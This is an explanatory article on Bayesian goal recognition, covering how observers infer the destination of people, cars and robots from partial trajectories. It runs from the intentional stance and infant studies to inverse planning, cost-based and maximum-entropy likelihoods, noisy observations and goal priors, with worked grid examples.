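# Inferring the goals of people, cars and robots from partial observations of their motion with Bayesian models

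## What does it mean to infer a goal from part of a movement?

Goal inference means estimating where a person, vehicle or robot is heading from the part of its movement observed so far. People do this all the time, in crowds and at road crossings, mostly without noticing, and psychologists study how. Engineers want something similar for self-driving cars, service robots and surveillance systems. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) lists these as the main applications of anticipating human motion. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that deals with choosing sequences of actions, usually call the problem goal recognition.

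Suppose a woman walks down an office corridor with a kitchen on her left and, further along, a meeting room on her right. Her first few steps give an onlooker no reason to favour either room, because she would take those steps on the way to both. Then she walks past the kitchen door and starts to veer right. She is still ten metres from the meeting room and may never go in, but the onlooker now has good reason to expect that she will. Walking past the kitchen is evidence of her goal only because people going to the meeting room do it more often than people going to the kitchen, who seldom walk past it.

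The woman is the *agent* and the onlooker is the *observer*, though a camera and a program can also be the observer. Her *goal* is the state she is trying to reach, here a room. Her *beliefs* are what she takes to be true of the building. She acts on them whether or not they are correct, so if she wrongly thinks the kitchen is the second door along, her walking past the first is no sign that she isn't hungry. The observer has only a *partial trajectory*, the stretch of the walk seen so far, perhaps with a gap where a pillar blocked the view. Rudenko and colleagues define a path as a sequence of positions and a trajectory as a path plus its timing, so a pause outside the kitchen changes the trajectory without changing the path.

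Before she moves, the observer may already think one room is more likely than the other. At noon, it is probably the kitchen. The probability the observer gives each room at this point is the *goal prior*. The *likelihood* is the probability that she would take the observed steps if a given room were her destination. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of each room given the steps observed. A strong prior can outweigh weak evidence. If everyone knows there is free lunch in the kitchen and she drifts slightly to the right a few steps before its door, the observer should still think she is probably going there.

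Most of the difficulty is in working out the likelihoods. To do this, the observer needs a *generative model*, which takes a person's goal and beliefs and produces a plausible walk. Inference uses the model to work backwards from the walk to the goal. When the model describes how the agent plans, this procedure is called *inverse planning*. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) proposed it by analogy with the saying that vision is inverse graphics.

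Two observers can see the same steps, start with the same prior and make no arithmetic errors, yet infer different goals because they use different models of how people choose routes. In an example from *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026), a person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, one starting east and one starting north, but this person likes to start north, past a park. Today the person sets off due east. An observer who assumes only that people take the shortest route finds the two destinations about equally probable. An observer who knows about this preference concludes that the person is going to work.

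### Goals, next positions and lasting preferences

Two other problems involve the same recordings and much of the same mathematics, and people can easily mistake a solution to one for a solution to another.

Elhadad and colleagues define goal recognition as a task in which an observer is given a partial sequence of observations and a finite list of candidate goals, and must decide which goal best explains the sequence. The answer is either one goal or a probability for each goal on the list. In the corridor, it might be "the meeting room, very probably".

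*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes motion prediction as forecasting the states of an agent or a scene over the next few seconds from observations of the last few. This can be done without inferring a goal. Rudenko and colleagues sort the methods into physics-based ones, which project the current motion forward with equations, pattern-based ones, which learn typical movements from recorded data, and planning-based ones, which are based on reasoning about where the agent wants to go. A physics-based method would predict the position of the woman in the corridor half a second from now quite accurately without any information about rooms. Knowing her goal doesn't determine her next positions either, since she may pass a pillar on either side on her way to the same door. A driver deciding whether to brake mostly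 needs to know the positions, while a colleague deciding whether to switch on the projector needs to know the goal.

Human observers may also anticipate the path of a movement without anticipating its goal. An earlier study suggested that 11-month-olds who watch a hand grasp one of two objects expect it to reach for that same object after the objects swap places. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication across several laboratories, found that infants anticipated the path of the hand and not its goal.

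Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations of behaviour to recover a reward function, a numerical description of what the agent values and what it tries to avoid. Elhadad and colleagues note that it typically needs complete trajectories and a known model of how actions change the world, whereas goal recognition must work from the beginning of a single trajectory. A reward function is also meant to apply beyond one occasion, unlike a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) write in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people form new goals and beliefs for each situation, while their general preferences hold across situations. A month of recordings might show that the woman avoids the kitchen when it is crowded. Knowing this preference would help an observer set a better prior tomorrow, but it would not establish where she is going now.

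The term "inverse planning" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies. Rudenko and colleagues use it for methods that estimate a reward function or an action model from observed trajectories, and so learn about preferences or habits. In cognitive science it mostly means inferring the goal or belief behind a particular piece of behaviour, although Baker and colleagues gave "inverse reinforcement learning" as another name for it in 2009. Anyone reading across the two fields has to check whether a method outputs a destination or a reward function.

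### From the intentional stance to Bayesian models

The philosophical starting point for much of this work is Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies. People can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. They can predict from its design, as they do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. Or they can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applied this stance even to a chess computer and a thermostat. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system whose performance the strategy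 predicts and explains counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

That breadth lets a single method cover people, cars and robots. The observer doesn't have to decide whether a delivery robot really wants to reach the loading bay, as long as treating it as if it did gives good predictions. But Dennett's procedure predicts actions from desires, while goal inference has to work in the opposite direction. The rule of attributing whatever desires the agent ought to have also doesn't help much in the corridor example, because a sensible person might want either room.

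Psychologists around György Gergely and Gergely Csibra tested Dennett's idea in the laboratory. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation of two balls until the infants lost interest. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a thesis reviewing this research, describes the design. In the experimental condition, a rectangle stood between a small ball and a large one. The small ball approached the rectangle, went back, approached again, jumped over it and continued until it touched the large ball. Infants in the control condition saw a similar jump, but the rectangle was behind the small ball, where it obstructed nothing. Both groups then saw the scene without the rectangle, with the small ball either jumping as before or rolling straight to the large ball.

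Infants generally look longer at something new, which in this case was the straight path. But the experimental group looked longer at the old jump, and the control group showed no difference. Gergely's group took this to mean that infants in the experimental group had inferred the small ball's goal and expected it to get there efficiently, so a jump with no obstacle in the way surprised them. The control infants had never seen the ball move efficiently, so they had no reason to expect it to.

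Csibra and Gergely (1998) argued in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that the infants need not have been thinking about a mind. An infant could relate an action, an end state and the physical constraints, and judge whether the action is the most justifiable way to reach that end state, without considering the agent's beliefs. This simpler scheme works as long as those beliefs match reality, and Csibra and Gergely accept that it fails when someone acts on a false belief.

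Infants might be using an even simpler rule, that things go straight when nothing is in the way. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) tested this by making every path curved. A group of 20 six-month-olds watched a character leap over tall barriers and then saw it face a very short one. They looked for 16.2 seconds on average when it leapt needlessly high and 11.4 seconds when it leapt low, a difference that a rule about straight lines cannot explain. In a further experiment, infants expected the lower jump even from a character that had previously been jumping for no reason. This seems slightly at odds with the 1995 control group, but Liu and Spelke's character did have a real barrier to clear in the test, which may have revived the expectation.

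The effect is real but modest. Wik pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants and found an average standardised difference of 0.43 in the experimental conditions and nothing distinguishable from zero in the controls, along with signs that null results had gone unpublished. Looking time is also an imprecise measure of what infants expect. In the meta-analysis *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that looking time depends separately on how new a scene looks and how much it departs from an infant's expectations. In the 1995 design, the surprising jump was the familiar sight, so these two influences had opposite effects, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

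Computer scientists had meanwhile approached the problem through logic. Henry Kautz and James Allen developed a general theory of plan recognition in the 1980s. Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991) concentrates on "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer cannot assume that the agent is trying to make its intentions clear. Its example is a world with four self-contained activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbery involves getting a gun and going to a bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun cannot strictly deduce anything about the person's plan, because the rules only allow inferences from plans to steps. Kautz therefore assumes that the list of plans is complete, which implies that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. The person then goes to a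 bank. The observer can now deduce a robbery by also assuming that all the observed steps belong to a single plan unless there is reason to think otherwise.

That conclusion would be rash where many people hunt, because, as Kautz recognised, a person might cash a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. He granted that a major strength of a probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as more likely than others before anything is observed. The logical theory has no such prior, and it also requires a designer to list every way of achieving each goal in advance. This is feasible for recipes or computer commands, but not for walking routes, which can bend anywhere.

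Baker and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2005. They took from the infant studies the principle that agents pursue goals efficiently within the constraints of their surroundings, but assumed that an agent usually, rather than always, chooses the better action. They also replaced deduction with Bayesian inference. They pointed out that earlier probabilistic systems for plan recognition typically stored a table of which action goes with which situation. Such a table is of little use once somebody moves a wall, whereas a model that plans can work out a new route.

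Their experiment shows what probabilities add to a purely deductive account. Sixteen adults watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese through a box with one internal wall, after being told that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path. In one condition, the mouse ran directly to the cheese four times from different starting points. In the other, it ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box each time before going to the cheese. Every observer saw both conditions, and the first run was identical in the two. After every run, the observers rated from 1 to 7 which of two new paths the mouse would take next. When the runs were direct, they favoured the direct path throughout. When the mouse kept making its detour, they began by favouring the direct path just as much, then shifted towards the detour a little further with each run. A prior in favour of simple goals should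 weaken in this way as contrary evidence accumulates, whereas a purely deductive observer would have no reason to shift by degrees. The study was small and used a single maze, and the observers predicted paths without ever naming a goal, so their predictions are only indirect evidence that they inferred one.

The same model offers an explanation for how the control infants responded in the 1995 study. When the ball jumps with no obstacle in its way, the model raises the probability that the ball's goal includes passing through a point in mid-air. If the ball has that goal, the curved path is about as probable as the straight one, so neither should surprise the infants.

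Baker and colleagues then compared several versions of the model with human judgements in three experiments published in 2009. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) kept the Bayesian scheme but modelled the agent with fast randomised path planners, which are route-finding programs used in robotics. The observer therefore no longer had to compute a best action for every possible position.

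## How does a partial path become a probability for each goal?

Once an observer has a model of the agent, one formula turns a partial trajectory into probabilities. For each candidate goal G, Bayes' rule is

P(G | path) = P(path | G) × P(G) / Σ P(path | G′) × P(G′)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals G′. P(G) is the goal prior, P(path | G) is the likelihood and P(G | path) is the posterior. The bottom line is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to 1. An observer can therefore drop from the likelihood any factor that all the goals share, and some of the fastest methods depend on doing so.

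Most of this section uses one example, in which an agent moves across an empty floor divided into squares. It can step north, south, east or west, at a cost of 1 per step. It starts at (0,0). Goal A is at (10,0), ten steps east. Goal B is at (2,8), two steps east and eight north, so it is also ten steps away. The agent walks four steps east, to (4,0). Most people would guess A, but how confident they should be depends on how the likelihoods are computed. Sensible methods give A a probability from 0.81 to 0.94.

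### A model of the agent's choices

Baker and colleagues model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. In golf, for example, the state includes the position of the ball, every shot has a cost of 1, and a difficult shot may land in many places.

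In their mazes, the state is the agent's position together with the layout of walls and goals. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put. Moving straight or staying put costs 1, and moving diagonally costs √2. Costs stop once the agent reaches its goal.

A good first step may have the same cost as a bad one, so the observer needs to know what each step leads to. Dynamic programming works this out backwards from the goal, where the remaining cost is 0. At any other square, the remaining cost is the smallest total the agent can get by adding the cost of one action to the remaining cost of the square it leads to. A program applies this rule to every square repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. On the empty floor, each number is the distance to the goal in steps, and in a maze it includes any detours around walls. The cost of taking action a in state s, plus the remaining cost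 from the state it leads to, is usually written Q(s,a).

A perfectly efficient agent would always take the action with the lowest Q. Real agents don't, so the model makes cheaper actions more probable without making them certain. This is the softmax rule:

P(a | s, G) = exp(−β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s,a′))

The sum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and Q is computed separately for each goal. The rationality parameter β sets how much costs matter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the lowest-cost action. Each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by e to the power β. The value of β therefore depends on the unit of cost, so an observer who switches from metres to centimetres has to divide β by 100 to keep the same model.

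In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), Q is the expected cost for an agent that will keep making noisy choices, so it includes the effect of the agent's future mistakes. The arithmetic below ignores those mistakes and uses shortest distances.

The likelihood of a path given a goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps given that goal. Applying Bayes' rule after every step, with each posterior serving as the next prior, gives the same result as applying it once to the whole path. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) use the step-by-step method in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* to simulate the audience of an animation. Their program keeps a table of hypotheses about what the characters want and reweights it whenever a character moves.

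Suppose β = 0.5 on the grid. For an agent going to A, the first step east leads to a total cost of 10 and each of the other three steps to a total of 12, so east has a probability of 0.48. For an agent going to B, east and north are equally good, and east has a probability of 0.37. The second step has the same probabilities. The third and fourth steps take the agent past B's column, and an agent going to B would take them with probabilities of only 0.17 and 0.13. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the whole walk a likelihood of about 0.051 under A and 0.0031 under B. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.94.

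A high β makes an observer quick to draw conclusions. At β = 4, an action that adds two units of cost is about 3,000 times less probable than the efficient one, so a single misstep can nearly rule out the true goal. With a low β, a misstep counts less against the true goal, but the model never fits any path particularly well. Human judgements are a poor guide to the right value. In 2007, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch unfinished paths and rate three possible goals. The simplest version of the model, in which the agent keeps one goal throughout, had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.83 with the average ratings for every β they tried from 0.25 to 4. Richer assumptions about goals improved the fit much more than any change in β.

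### Comparing the costs of complete plans

Researchers in automated planning already had programs that could quickly find a single low-cost plan, and they wanted to use these to infer goals without computing a value for every state. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed how to get likelihoods from the costs of complete plans. Their 2009 method kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in the right order, so a small detour could rule out every candidate, including the true goal.

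The 2010 method calls the planner twice for each goal. One call finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions in order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

P(path | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Ramírez and Geffner make an ordinary planner account for the observations by adding facts to the planning problem that track a plan's progress through them. The last of these facts becomes true only once the plan has gone through the whole observed sequence. They call the planner twice, once to reach the goal with that fact true and once to reach it with that fact false.

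Their main example is a meandering walk on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals, where diagonal moves have a cost of √2. The new method ranks all six goals, which the 2009 method would have rejected. After six moves, complying with the observed path would add 3.17 to the cost of reaching one goal but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching another, which is therefore more probable. By the eleventh move, the goal that the agent eventually reaches is clearly the most probable.

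On the four-direction grid, the shortest plan to A that includes the observed steps takes 10 steps. It is the only shortest route, and any other takes at least two more steps, so the shortest plan that doesn't include the observed steps takes 12, and Δ is −2. For B, the shortest plan takes 14 steps if it includes the observed steps and 10 if it doesn't, so Δ is 4. With β = 0.5, the likelihood of the observed steps is 0.73 for A and 0.12 for B, which gives A a posterior probability of 0.86.

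Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. One involved moving around a grid, with an average of between seven and eight candidate goals. The true goal was among the top-ranked ones in 75% of cases when the observer saw 10% of the actions, and in every case when the observer saw 30% or more. These agents had followed optimal plans, though, which makes their goals easier to infer. An optimal planner took between 73 and 436 seconds per problem on the computers of the time. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, was equally accurate on the grid problems and took 4 to 13 seconds.

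Route-finding programs have trouble with one of the two calls. They can easily pass through a given square or treat it as blocked, but "miss at least one of these squares" is an awkward request. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, replace that call with the cheapest route of any kind. What remains is the detour, meaning the extra distance the agent will have travelled if it goes to G by way of the observed path:

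detour(G) = cost of the cheapest route to G through the observed positions − cost of the cheapest route to G

They prove that this detour equals the older cost difference unless every shortest route to G runs through all the observed positions. A is an exception here because its only shortest route is the straight line through those positions. Its detour is 0, but the older formula gives −2.

The simplest way to use the detour is to give each goal the weight exp(−β × detour) in place of a likelihood. For the walk to (4,0), the detour is 0 for A. For B it is 4, because the agent has walked four steps and still has ten to go on a trip that needed only ten. With β = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.135, so with equal priors the probability of A is 1/1.135, or 0.88. If the observer thinks the agent is more erratic and sets β to 0.1, B's weight rises to 0.67 and the probability of A is only 0.60.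 If β is 0.5 but the prior on A is 0.1, the walk raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.45, which still leaves B slightly more probable.

Masters and Sardina use Ramírez and Geffner's formula, instead of a plain exponential, to convert the detour into a likelihood. A detour of zero then gets a likelihood of one half rather than a weight of 1, and the probability of A becomes 0.81.

They show that the route already walked does not affect the ranking of the goals. The length of the observed stretch is part of every goal's detour, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The ranking depends only on how far each goal is from the agent now and how far it was from the start. In the example, A is now four steps closer and B is as far away as it was. With the plain exponential weight, leaving out the observed stretch keeps the posterior at exactly 0.88. With the other formula, only the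 order of the goals is guaranteed to stay the same, because 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)) flattens out near 1 when Δ is strongly negative.

This is convenient for an airport, say, where an operator could work out in advance which gate is most probable at every point of the terminal, for each entrance. The operator can even skip the probabilities. With equal priors, A is certain to be the most probable goal at every point closer to it than

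(distance from A to B + distance from start to A − distance from start to B) / 2

With more than two goals, the operator takes the smallest of these values across A's rivals. On the grid this is (16 + 10 − 10)/2, or 8 steps. The agent reaches that boundary at (2,0), where the detours to A and B are both zero, and the next step east breaks the tie. But the same result means that a passenger who has zigzagged between all the gates gets the same ranking of gates as one who walked directly to the same spot. Masters and Sardina concede that the direct walker arguably deserves a higher probability for the gate ahead, and that neither their method nor the original can provide it.

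The detour formula is much faster than the original. On maps of connected rooms of 512 by 512 squares, with a random fifth of an optimal path visible, the original formula took 68 seconds on average, the detour formula 3.3 and the version that uses only the latest position 2.9. With more of the path visible, the original often ran past a three-minute limit. The probabilities also depend heavily on β. The tests used 0.1 throughout, because at 1 the probabilities tended to be 0 or 1 and at 0.01 they were nearly equal. The optimal routes in these rooms had an average cost of 372, so detours could add a lot of cost. Because β multiplies that added cost, even a small β could have a large effect on the probabilities.

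### One cheapest route or all of them

The weight exp(−β × detour) uses the most efficient completion of the path to approximate all possible completions. Ramírez and Geffner make the same approximation and acknowledge its drawback. Suppose a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one fits the observations. If the agent is equally likely to choose each plan, it should produce the observed actions a quarter of the time. Their formula gives one half because it compares only the best plan that fits with the best plan that doesn't, regardless of how many of each there are.

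The alternative is to assign a probability to every complete path and add up the ones that begin as observed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a distribution for this, which they developed for noisy data on driving and used to infer destinations and routes from partial trajectories. With a single cost and a fixed goal, it takes the form

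P(whole path | G) = exp(−β × cost of path) / Z(start, G)

Here Z(start, G), the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all paths from the start to G, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions over paths with a given average cost, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the agent beyond that average. The derivation is exact when actions always have their intended effect and must be modified otherwise.

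To get the likelihood of a partial path that has reached position x, the observer sums over everything the agent might do from there:

P(partial path | G) = exp(−β × cost so far) × Z(x, G) / Z(start, G)

If the observer keeps only the largest term in each Z, the one for the optimal route, the right-hand side becomes exp(−β × detour). So the detour weight is the maximum-entropy likelihood computed from only the optimal route from x and the optimal route from the start, instead of all routes. It is close to the full likelihood when β is high and each goal has a single optimal route from each of those points.

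The detour weight and route counting give very different probabilities at (2,0), after only two steps east. Suppose the agent is perfectly efficient (a very large β). It is still on a shortest route to both goals, so the detour weight gives each a probability of one half. But there are 45 shortest routes from the start to B, which differ in when the two eastward steps come, and only one begins with both. An agent going to B that chose evenly among the 45 would start this way once in 45 trips on average, whereas an agent going to A would always do so. Counting routes therefore gives A a probability of 0.98.

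The table has the posterior of A on this grid with equal priors. The softmax row uses shortest distances, as before.

| Method | 2 steps east, β = 0.5 | 4 steps east, β = 0.5 | 2 steps east, perfectly efficient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour weight | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Cost difference, original formula | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Softmax, step by step | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Maximum entropy over whole paths | no finite sum | no finite sum | 0.98 |

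All four methods give goal A a probability of 1 when a perfectly efficient agent has walked four steps east. They give different probabilities when a path is efficient for both goals, because they treat equally good routes differently.

The entries without a number are cases where β is so low that the sum over paths is infinite. The number of paths on an open grid grows almost fourfold with each extra step, while at β = 0.5 the weight of a path shrinks only by a factor of 1.65, so the long, indirect paths together outweigh the direct ones. An observer using such a low β has to limit the length of paths or forbid loops. The detour weight avoids the problem, but at this β it is better to think of it as a rule of thumb than as an approximation to the full sum.

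Choosing step by step also differs from choosing among whole paths. Suppose three equally long routes lead to a goal, and two of them share their first corridor. A softmax agent at the entrance takes each corridor half the time, because both are equally good, so the two routes that share a corridor get a quarter each and the third gets a half. The maximum-entropy distribution over whole paths gives each route a third. When actions have deterministic effects, the two models become identical if the remaining cost in the softmax rule is defined as −log(Z)/β, which is lower for a corridor that leads to more good routes.

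Masters and Sardina dispute that the original formula's handling of equally good routes is worth the extra computation. Ramírez and Geffner wanted an observation on a goal's only shortest route to raise that goal's probability, because the observation is more likely given such a goal. Masters and Sardina reply with a grid on which one goal has two shortest routes and another has 3,003. Each goal has a shortest route through the observed square, and the original formula gives the two goals the same probability. They argue that if the number of routes matters, it should matter here too. The objection is sound, but it can also be read as an argument for counting the routes properly. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) define a likelihood that takes the number of routes into account. They sample plans for the goal, give each a weight, and divide the total weight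 of the plans that begin with the observed actions by the total weight of the sample. They use this likelihood to guide a planner's search, but the definition also applies to observing an agent.

Counting routes works poorly on open ground because the result depends on the size of the grid squares. Halving the width of the squares raises the number of shortest routes to B from 45 to 4,845. If the squares were originally a metre wide, the same two-metre walk east becomes evidence a hundred times stronger, although nothing about the agent has changed. The softmax model has this problem to a lesser degree, and the detour weight doesn't have it. People crossing a lobby don't choose among thousands of staircase-shaped paths. Counting makes much more sense on a road network, where the alternatives are real streets.

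### Gaps and unreliable sensors

So far the observer has seen every step. If it misses some, it can sum over what might have happened in between. Baker and colleagues do this for actions in the 2007 model, since an observer sees only the positions that result from them: the probability of moving from one position to the next is the total over all the actions that could have caused the move. Missing positions work the same way. If the observer sees the agent at s₁ and then two steps later at s₃, the likelihood is

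P(s₁ → s₃ | G) = Σ P(s₁ → s₂ | G) × P(s₂ → s₃ | G)

with the sum taken over every position s₂ that the agent could have passed through.

On the grid, suppose the agent disappears behind a pillar at (0,0) and reappears two steps later at (1,1). It went either east and then north or north and then east. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.5, these routes have probabilities of 0.083 and 0.064 for an agent going to A, and 0.134 each for one going to B. The observer doesn't have to decide which route the agent took, because adding the two gives 0.147 for A and 0.267 for B, which makes the probability that the agent is going to A 0.35.

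A noisy sensor adds one more factor, the probability of the reading given the true position. Suppose a camera confuses the squares to the east and north of the start one time in five, and it reports that the agent's first step was east. If the agent is going to A, the probability of this report is 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.17, or 0.42. For B it is 0.37, the same as without noise, because east and north are equally probable for that goal. The posterior probability of A is then 0.53, compared with 0.57 for a perfect camera. Noise that doesn't depend on the goal weakens the evidence and leaves the posterior closer to the prior.

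A long path has an enormous number of possible histories, so instead of listing them, the observer can keep one number per square for each goal. This number is the joint probability of all the readings so far and the agent being in that square now. At each time step, the observer spreads these numbers to neighbouring squares according to the softmax rule, then multiplies each by the probability of the new reading. The sum over all squares after the last reading is the likelihood for that goal. The computation grows in proportion to the number of time steps rather than the number of possible histories.

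The cost-based methods fill each gap in the observations with the lowest-cost actions. Ramírez and Geffner require only that a plan contain the observed actions in order, with anything in between, and Masters and Sardina treat the observed positions as waypoints. Neither method allows for false readings, so a position the agent never visited becomes a required stop and can add a detour on the way to the true goal. Masters and Sardina mention a later extension of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method that assigns weights to missing and unreliable observations.

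Missing observations do more damage when a goal has many good plans. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the standard test problems include only one observed sequence per goal, so they can't be used to check whether a program recognises the goal when the agent pursues it in another way. They generated five plans for each goal and tested a program that looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. When the program had to succeed on all five versions, 93% of the goals it chose were correct with every action visible, 54% with half of them visible and 13% with a tenth. This program doesn't compute plan costs or likelihoods, so these figures don't carry over to the methods above. The limitation of the standard tests does apply to those methods,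 because the tests come from Ramírez and Geffner's problems.

### From goals back to future movement

An observer who has a posterior over goals can use it to forecast what the agent will do next. Baker and colleagues work out the probability of a future movement under each goal and average the results, weighting each goal by its posterior:

P(future | path) = Σ P(future | path, G) × P(G | path)

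For the agent at (4,0), the softmax model with β = 0.5 gave A a probability of 0.94. The next step is east with a probability of 0.48 if the goal is A and 0.13 if it is B, so the overall probability of east is 0.46. The observer is nearly certain of the agent's goal but, because β is so low, still expects it to step in some other direction more often than not. β controls both how fast evidence accumulates and how erratic the predicted movement is, so a value that produces sensible posteriors may produce forecasts that look far too random.

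The formula averages probabilities, and averaging positions instead would be a mistake. Suppose an efficient agent is at (2,0) and the observer thinks A and B are equally probable. Three steps later the agent will be at (5,0) if it is going to A and at (2,3) if it is going to B. The average of those positions is (3.5, 1.5), which is on neither route. A car or robot that needs to keep out of the agent's way should plan for both places. If it plans for only one goal as soon as that goal becomes slightly more probable, it ignores the other, which is still possible.

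## Where do the candidate goals and their prior probabilities come from?

The grid example had two goals, each usually with a prior probability of one half. A real observer needs a source for both the candidate goals and their prior probabilities.

Earlier Bayesian models typically give every candidate goal the same prior probability (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*). This makes sense in a laboratory maze with three marked letters, where only the movement distinguishes one letter from another. In a building, the priors depend on how the designer draws up the list of goals. Suppose the meeting room in the office corridor has two doors and the designer lists each door as a separate goal. The room then starts with a probability of 2/3 and the kitchen with 1/3, although nobody has learnt anything about the woman. A room that isn't on the list has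 a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero even if she walks straight towards it.

The observer may also know something that makes some goals more likely than others. For example, very few people who walk up to a locked door are burglars, and two people walking side by side are probably going to the same place.

### Nearby goals and habitual ones

Zhang and colleagues measured which goal people expect a player to have before seeing any movement. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box around a small walled grid towards a goal. Some of the goals were impossible to reach. After trying the puzzles themselves, 95 participants saw the same maps with two possible goals and rated which goal another player was aiming for. In 20 of these trials, the other player had not yet moved.

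When only one of the goals was possible, 61% of the answers favoured it. This seems to have been partly a preference for easy goals. On maps where one goal was much easier than the other, people favoured it about equally whether the harder one was merely hard or actually impossible. Zhang and colleagues summarised these expectations in a formula:

P(A) = s_B / (s_A + s_B)

Here s is a goal's difficulty, which is 5 plus the number of steps in the shortest solution. An impossible goal counts as 26 steps, as many as the hardest achievable goal. Each goal's prior is inversely proportional to its difficulty. If the kitchen is 5 steps away and the meeting room 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, and the kitchen gets a prior of 2/3. The formula's priors had a correlation of 0.91 with the average judgements on the 20 maps, but Zhang and colleagues devised the formula to fit those judgements, so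 new maps would be a harder test.

Once the player moved, these expectations mattered much less. On maps where the first real choice of direction was informative, people gave the possible goal an average probability of 0.56 before any movement. This probability rose to 0.81 after a step towards that goal and fell to 0.24 after a step towards the impossible one. When Zhang and colleagues compared complete models with human judgements, changing the prior made much less difference than changing the likelihood.

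A prior can also come from past journeys. Suppose an observer has watched the woman leave her desk ten times, eight times for the kitchen, twice for the meeting room and never for the print room. Using these proportions directly would rule out the print room. A common correction adds one imaginary visit to each room, which gives priors of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The imaginary visits matter less as the record grows. Zhang and colleagues know of only a small body of work on goal recognition that learns priors from earlier episodes, but they studied the effect of difficulty. A learned prior also needs enough data for each circumstance (lunchtime on Mondays, say), and it goes out of date if her habits change.

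### Goals that change and goals with stops on the way

So far, each agent has had one fixed goal. Baker and colleagues began their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, then turns and runs back. She might be erratic, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. They turned each explanation into a prior over goals.

Their model M1 assumes a single goal that never changes. Any departure from an efficient path must then be noise, so M1 can explain the woman's turn only if β is low.

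M2 allows the goal to change after any step. In the version that Baker and colleagues published in 2007, where the numbering of M2 and M3 is the other way round, the agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ and otherwise switches to one of the others, all equally likely. The observer has to allow for this before using each new step. With two goals, the calculation is

P(A) before the next step = (1 − γ) × P(A) + γ × P(B)

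This pulls the probabilities towards each other, so old evidence gradually fades.

Under the simple heuristic H, the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards. Baker and colleagues treat H as the extreme case of M2, in which the agent may choose a new goal at every step and its earlier movements give no information about its present goal.

The table applies these three models to the grid. The agent takes its four steps east and then turns north, perhaps because it has changed its mind. Each entry is the probability of A, with equal priors, β = 0.5 and, for M2, γ = 0.25.

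| Model | After 4 steps east | Then 1 north | 2 north | 3 north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| H, latest step only | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

After three steps in the wrong direction, M1 still gives A a slightly higher probability because it combines those steps with all the earlier evidence. H's probabilities change immediately, but they never become more extreme than a single step can justify. M2's probabilities are less extreme than M1's while the agent walks east, and they change much sooner after the turn.

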